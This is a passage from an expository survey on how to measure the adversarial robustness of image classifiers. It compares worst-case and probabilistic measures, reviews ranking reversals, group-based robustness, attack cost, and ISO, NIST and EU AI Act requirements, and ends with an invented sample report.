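In tests on 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks, the average scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.58, below the distances of 1.08 to 1.94 at which Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded. The tests included no undefended networks, where a confident but wrong bound would be easiest to expose. The score's rank correlation with RobustBench was 0.66. It rose to 0.90 after calibration, but calibration adjusts the output layer so that the scores rank the networks as Carlini and Wagner's attack does, so the calibrated score is no longer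 attack-agnostic. With softmax as the output layer, the best correlation after calibration was −0.50, so the choice of output layer can roughly reverse the ranking without changing any of the classifier's labels.

Sampling error is a smaller problem. Li and colleagues prove that about 32,000 images are enough to estimate the mean to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, but they used only 500. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of bounded quantities, limits the error to about 0.08 even with 500 images.

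Because the score needs only confidences, it can compare groups of images on a service whose network is secret. Li and colleagues computed it for six online services that predict a person's gender from a photograph, and all six scored lower on faces with glasses. They checked one service with Square Attack, and its accuracy under attack was 65.8% on faces with glasses and 89.0% on faces without. The score is useful here because it takes little computation and indicates where to look for weaknesses. This use does not depend on the faulty guarantee.

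### Whether worst-case measures demand too much

Webb and colleagues argue that most applications can accept some risk, so it is enough to show that failures are sufficiently rare. They also object that minimum distortion gives little information about how common adversarial examples are. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adds that failure probability also covers the worst case, because it is zero if no adversarial example exists. But sampling cannot establish that the probability is exactly zero.

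Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that adversarial training overfits to extreme cases at the expense of broader security. Their results do show a trade-off, since the network with the best probabilistic robustness does much worse under PGD than the one trained on PGD. But they count this trade-off as a gain in "overall distributional security", which is right only if the changes to inputs in deployment resemble the random ones they tested.

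The argument for worst-case measures is that attackers search for counterexamples. Webb and colleagues concede that where there is "an explicit and effective adversary", the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes fraud detection as having real opponents who keep adapting, which is why researchers there want certified guarantees, although the existing ones cover only limited attacks.

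Each side is right about different deployments. Failure probability suits a factory camera with a noisy sensor, or an aircraft system whose position readings are slightly off, because nothing selects the worst error. It also lets an operator estimate losses. At one failure per million images, a camera that classifies ten million images a day fails about ten times a day, which may be acceptable for sorting parcels but not for braking a car. Spam filters, malware detectors and ad blockers need a worst-case measure because the people they block will try again. Of the networks in the table, the one from probabilistic adversarial training is probably the better choice for the factory, and one from a method like MART is better for the spam filter.

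A self-driving car needs both measures because it must handle rain, which occurs independently of the network's weaknesses, and may also encounter a sticker that someone put on a road sign to fool the network. Averaging the two risks into one number would hide the risk of deliberate attack.

### When the assumed distribution is wrong

Even without an attacker, a failure probability can be badly wrong if the real changes do not follow p. Suppose a linear classifier fails one time in a million under Gaussian noise. If the standard deviation of the real noise is 10% larger than assumed, the failure rate is about eight in a million. If it is twice as large, the rate is almost 1%, nearly nine thousand times the estimate.

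The noise used in a test can also match a real disturbance in size but not in pattern. If a linear classifier of CIFAR-10 images has equal weights, a lamp that brightens every pixel value by 0.01 moves the score about 55 times as far as independent noise of the same l2 size. No change of that size moves the score further, and this one occurs without an attacker. An evaluator who had tested only independent noise would not have expected it.

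If no change is more than M times as likely in reality as under p, the real failure probability is at most M times the one under p. This bound can help when a network has only a few inputs, such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft. For images, M is usually enormous or infinite, because small differences between the two distributions multiply over thousands of pixel values.

The choice of distribution can also change which network looks better. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, PGD training beats MART by a point at the smaller noise scale and loses by more than a point at the larger one. An evaluator therefore has to justify the distribution with measurements from the deployment, such as recorded sensor errors, and repeat the estimate when the cameras, lighting or users change.

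## What a general security measure would have to state

Choosing between networks would be easier if one number could rank them by security. That ranking would have to stay the same when the evaluator changes the test slightly, but published results show that a small change in the limit on perturbation size can reverse a ranking.

### A reversal between 0.3 and 0.35

Schott and colleagues compared Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network with their own classifier, Binary ABS. ABS, short for "analysis by synthesis", has a generative model for each of the ten digits. To classify an image, it looks for the best reconstruction each model can produce and picks the digit whose model fits the image best. Binary ABS first rounds every pixel to black or white.

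At an l-infinity limit of 0.3, the PGD-trained network kept 88% accuracy under all of Schott and colleagues' attacks combined, and Binary ABS kept 77%. But the median change that fooled the PGD-trained network was 0.34, compared with 0.44 for Binary ABS, so at any limit between these two values, only Binary ABS has accuracy above 50%. They conclude that a limit of 0.35 would strongly favour Binary ABS.

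The threshold filters in the PGD-trained network probably explain much of this, because an attacker who can raise a black pixel to 0.35 exceeds the lower threshold of 0.3. Binary ABS rounds at 0.5 and still treats a pixel at 0.35 as black.

All of these figures are upper bounds. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that attackers cannot compute gradients through ABS, which may make it look more robust than it is. A stronger attack on Binary ABS could undo the reversal, but the PGD-trained network would still be weak just beyond 0.3.

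### Curves, medians and weights

An accuracy curve shows how accurate a network remains under perturbations of every size. For one norm, let A(ε) be the share of images whose minimum distortion is larger than ε. The curve starts at the network's ordinary accuracy and falls as ε grows. If one network's curve is above another's at every ε, the first network is more robust in that norm whatever limit is set on perturbation size, but if the curves cross, the ranking depends on the limit.

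The median distortion is the point where the curve falls to 50%. It needs no limit, and extreme values hardly affect it. Schott and colleagues counted a failed attack as an infinite distance, so a single failure would have made the mean infinite. When all distances are finite, the mean is the area under the curve:

mean distortion = ∫ A(ε) dε, from 0 to infinity

The median doesn't describe the rest of the curve. Suppose that one network fails at a distance of 0.01 on 49% of images and at 0.5 on the others, while a second network fails at 0.4 on every image. The first has the higher median, but an attacker limited to 0.1 can fool it on almost half of the images and can't fool the second at all. In a milder case from Schott and colleagues' results, an ordinary network that rounds its input pixels had the same l-infinity median as the PGD-trained network, 0.34, but its accuracy at 0.3 was 24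 points lower.

A single score of the form ∫ w(ε)A(ε) dε needs a weight w(ε) for each perturbation size ε. Putting all the weight on one size gives the accuracy at that size, and weighting all sizes equally gives the mean distortion. The right weights depend on which changes an attacker can make and how much harm those changes do, so they can't be derived mathematically.

An evaluator who uses several norms also has to decide how, for example, a brightness change of 0.3 compares with 12 completely altered pixels. The table shows accuracy under all of Schott and colleagues' attacks.

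| Network | l2 limit 1.5 | l-infinity limit 0.3 | 12 changed pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Binary ABS | 39% | 77% | 82% |
| ABS | 80% | 8% | 78% |

Any of the three networks can come first, depending on how the columns are weighted. With equal weights, Binary ABS leads with an average of 66%. If l2 gets half the weight and the other two columns a quarter each, ABS leads with 61.5% to Binary ABS's 59.3%. If l-infinity gets 90% and the others 5% each, the PGD-trained network leads with 81%.

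Worst-case accuracy needs no weights, but the choice of limits has a similar effect on it. It cannot exceed the lowest figure in a network's row, so the PGD-trained network scores 0%. The median number of changed pixels that fooled this network was four, so with a limit of three, its accuracy in the last column would have been at least 50%. Its worst-case accuracy could then be as high as 35%, close to the 39% maximum for Binary ABS.

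### Sets, bounds and search methods

A robustness figure therefore needs to be reported with the perturbation set and the range of perturbation sizes it covers. The range should extend past the limit used in training, or the evaluation will miss a sudden drop like the one beyond size 0.3.

The figure must also be labelled as an upper bound, a lower bound or an estimate. Schott and colleagues calculated a lower bound of 0.69 on ABS's mean l2 distortion, while the median distance their attacks found was 2.3. The calculation assumes that the search for the best reconstruction succeeded, which they consider very likely but have not proved. The 0.69 is therefore an estimate of a lower bound and not a certificate.

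A general security measure should not depend on a single attack, because different attacks can rank the same networks in opposite orders. At the l2 limit of 1.5, the Boundary Attack left the PGD-trained network with 37% accuracy and Binary ABS with 91%, while PGD with numerically estimated gradients left them with 88% and 63%. Either attack alone would have indicated a large difference, but all the attacks combined put the two networks only four points apart. A proof avoids this dependence on the choice of attack, and a varied suite of attacks reduces it.

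A measure also has to cover several kinds of change, both separately and combined on the same image, because Tramèr and Boneh's networks could resist one kind and still fail against another or against a combination.

### The attacker's goal

Robust accuracy counts every wrong label equally, although an attacker may care about only some of them. *Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an attacker who wants to make self-driving cars brake suddenly. The attack works if a car misclassifies a 120 km/h sign as a stop sign or a 30 km/h limit, but not as a 100 km/h limit. Standard targeted tests don't measure this threat either, because they aim for one particular wrong label and this attacker would accept any of seven.

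Lin and colleagues define robustness through an experiment like those used to define security in cryptography. The evaluator lists the attacker's possible goals. Each goal is a set of pairs (s, t), where s is an input's true class and t is the label the attacker wants for it. The attacker receives some inputs, changes them within the perturbation set, and wins by achieving all the pairs in any one goal. Group-based robustness is the probability that the attacker loses. In the ordinary test, every pair with s ≠ t is a separate goal.

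An attacker's goal can also require several errors at once. In another of their examples, a bank vault opens only when a face recognition system identifies three different employees. If the system mistakes every burglar for the same employee, its accuracy on the burglars' faces is 0%, but the vault stays shut. If it rejects 97 of 100 burglars and mistakes the other three for three different employees, the vault opens.

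To test whether existing measures already capture group-based robustness, Lin and colleagues trained networks on photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. For each combination of six architectures and two norms, they trained 100 copies that differed only in their random starting weights. Within each combination, the correlations of group-based robustness with ordinary accuracy, untargeted robustness and targeted robustness were between −0.4 and 0.4. The copies were similar on the usual measures, which tends to keep correlations low, so a more varied set of networks might show a stronger link. Still, a developer who chose among these copies by robust accuracy would have learned little about their group-based robustness.

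On the same images, group-based robustness to a single error cannot be lower than true robust accuracy, because every successful braking attack is also an ordinary misclassification. But robust accuracy can hide a weakness. If speed-limit signs make up 20% of the test images and the network is vulnerable only on those, its robust accuracy is 80% even if the braking attack succeeds on every one of them.

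Measuring group-based robustness still requires a good search for attacks. The measure is defined relative to a particular attacker, so a measured value can fall when someone finds a better attack.

### What the attacker knows and pays

Security also covers more than adversarial examples. NIST divides attacks on predictive models into those that disrupt a service, cause wrong outputs, or reveal private information. It lists six capabilities an attacker may have, including control over training data, test inputs or source code. Robust accuracy concerns wrong outputs caused by changes to test inputs. A network with perfect robust accuracy could still reveal its training data. Poisoned training data could also have given it a backdoor that responds to a pattern outside the tested limits.

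Even for adversarial examples, the result depends on what the attacker knows. The competition-winning image denoiser, for example, failed completely against attackers who took it into account. A measure should state whether the attacker knows the network, its preprocessing and its defences.

A measure of security could also state how much effort a successful attack takes, much as safes are rated by how many minutes they resist a burglar's tools. The number of queries is a natural unit for an online service that can limit them. Computing time matters more when attackers have their own copy of the network. Money can combine queries, computing time and labour in a single figure.

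The measured number of queries per success depends on the attack. On the ordinary robust network that Melis and colleagues tested, APGD with cross-entropy used about 690 queries per success, and the full AutoAttack suite used about 20,800. An attacker who doesn't mind which images fail would choose the first, so the lower figure is the relevant one, but it is still only an upper bound on the fewest queries per success that any attack could achieve. A lower bound would need a proof that the attacker's problem is hard, as in the classifier that checks digital signatures.

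Better attacks make a cost figure out of date even if the network stays the same. The simplest braking attack on a 120 km/h sign runs a separate search for each of the seven useful labels. Lin and colleagues replaced these with one search that minimises

Σ max(0, zᵢ + δ − z_T), summed over all labels i outside T

where T is the set of useful labels, z_T is the highest score among them and δ is a tiny positive number. The sum is zero only when a useful label has the highest score. This search found about as many adversarial examples as the separate ones and reduced computation by a factor of up to the number of target labels. In the vault example, the burglars could first estimate who might pass for which employee and try only the most promising pairs. Compared with random choices, this reduced the number of attempts by up to 99%, so a system rated at 1,000 attempts might withstand only ten.

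Automation reduces labour costs in the same way. Two of the AI agents in Eniolade's experiment each programmed and ran a complete audit for less than a dollar, so a rating that includes an expert's wages may soon be too high. An attacker can also reuse a result. If an adversarial example costs $1,000 to find and works on 100,000 identical cameras, the cost is one cent per camera. Anyone reporting a cost should therefore give its date, the cheapest known attack, the prices used and whether the attacker can reuse the result.

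### When the method does not apply

Some measures, including CLEVER and multi-level splitting, can give their best scores when their samples miss the regions that matter, with no indication that the estimate has failed.

Unlike a first-order attack, formal verification can distinguish a robust network from an inconclusive test. The ISO (2023) standard on formal methods for neural networks allows three results: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. If a verifier runs out of time, the result is inconclusive, so the network isn't counted as robust.

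Evaluators could mark the result of an attack or a sensitivity score as inconclusive if repeated runs disagree or if it shows any of the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list. The MNIST network's threshold filters gave few such signs, so passing these checks does not guarantee that the method works.

### What official standards ask for

In its taxonomy, NIST aims to standardise terms, classify attacks and discuss mitigations. Its stated aims do not include choosing a measure of robustness. NIST warns that many mitigations are "empirical and limited in nature" and that new attacks may defeat them.

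The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with measurement more directly. Part 1 gives background on existing methods (ISO, 2021), and part 2 covers formal methods. A draft of part 3, circulated for comment, covers statistical methods (ISO, 2025). Voting on the draft had closed by June 2026, but ISO still listed it as under development.

The draft includes several of the requirements above. Organisations must document where they intend to use the system, identify the perturbations it may face, and test meaningful combinations of them. They must also set a threshold before the test and justify it. The draft does not supply the thresholds, so two organisations could reach opposite verdicts on the same network.

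The draft suggests measuring adversarial robustness by the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation, and names FGSM and PGD among the methods for producing the perturbations. Testing at only one maximum size would miss a reversal like the one between 0.3 and 0.35. Testing with FGSM alone can also be badly misleading, as it was for the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples.

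Another measure in the draft is the drop in performance under perturbation, where a smaller drop means more robustness. A network that gives every image the same label has no drop. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the AD-CERT student falls by 17.0 points under attack and the RobustBench leader by 20.0, although the leader's accuracy under attack is 37 points higher. Accuracy under attack is therefore a more useful measure than the drop.

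ISO also advises using scores based on the local Lipschitz constant only to compare models, not as an absolute assessment. This caution is sensible, but comparisons can fail too, as CLEVER's did for the network with bounded ReLUs. In the draft, ISO also treats low entropy, meaning confident predictions, as a sign of robustness, although rescaling a network's last layer can raise its confidence without removing any adversarial examples.

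The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices or to assess people's creditworthiness. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but prescribes no measure of robustness. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must declare their system's accuracy and the metrics they used, but the article does not require them to declare a robustness figure.

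The Act also uses the word "robustness" differently from most machine learning researchers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that robustness in Article 15 concerns accidental errors and faults, while deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples, come under cybersecurity. In ISO's draft, by contrast, adversarial robustness is a kind of robustness. A company could therefore report a low failure rate under random noise as "robustness" in the Act's sense, and a reader could mistake it for resistance to attack.

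Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Act regulates whole systems, while most research tests models. They argue that providers must assess each component separately and then combine the results. The Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidental errors but only "resilient" to attacks. They read this as a slightly lower standard for attacks because providers have less control over them.

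European standards may eventually specify how to measure either property, and providers who follow an approved standard will be presumed to comply. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page describes a draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, which covers adversarial examples and is meant to provide objective criteria. The German standards body DIN (2026) accepted comments on it until 15 July 2026. A separate standard on accuracy and robustness, listed in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* project, is also a draft. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports, which leaves some time to settle the details. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page.

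### A sample report

Suppose a company has trained a network to recognise traffic signs, and the network classifies 97.0% of 10,000 unaltered test images correctly. The company's report might contain the following figures, which are invented for this example.

| Measure | l-infinity changes up to 2/255 | Rotations up to 15 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy (lower bound) | 61% | 82% |
| Accuracy under attack (upper bound) | 74% | 85% |
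| Average accuracy under random changes (estimate) | 96.5% | 92% |
| Images with no error in 10,000 random changes | 95% | 85% |

The report would also state the conditions and the results that don't fit in the table:

- **Attacker:** knows the network and all preprocessing.
- **Search:** AutoAttack and an adaptive attack for l-infinity changes, and a test at every tenth of a degree for rotations.
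- **Larger changes:** 41% accuracy under attack at an l-infinity limit of 4/255.
- **Both changes on one image:** 58% accuracy under attack, with no certificate.
- **Goal:** the braking attack succeeds on 9% of speed-limit signs.
- **Cost:** 700 gradient computations per successful l-infinity attack, using the cheapest method known in November 2026.
- **Inconclusive results:** the verifier left 1,300 images undecided for l-infinity changes and 300 for rotations.

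The first two rows show that the true robust accuracy is between 61% and 74% for l-infinity changes and between 82% and 85% for rotations. The company could narrow the first range with a longer verification run or a better attack. The ranges don't overlap, so the network is more robust to these rotations than to these l-infinity changes, but different limits on these changes could reverse the order.

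The order reverses when the changes are random, with rotations causing more errors than noise. An engineer worried about crooked signs should therefore work on rotations first, while one worried about attackers should start with the l-infinity changes. The average for rotations assumes that all angles up to 15 degrees are equally likely, so the company should check that assumption against photographs of real signs.

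The last row shows how much random testing can miss. A rotation varies only in its angle, so 10,000 random angles cover the range well and give the same 85% as the systematic test. An l-infinity change can alter thousands of pixel values independently. Random testing finds no error on 95% of images, but attacks fool the network on at least 26%.

If a rival network has a certified accuracy of 76% at the same l-infinity limit and on the same images, it is more robust than this one on that test, and no attack invented later can change that. If the rival's range is 65% to 72%, the two ranges overlap, so they don't show which network is more robust. If the company later adds a step that compresses each image before classification, none of these figures automatically applies to the new system, and the company has to run the tests and proofs again.
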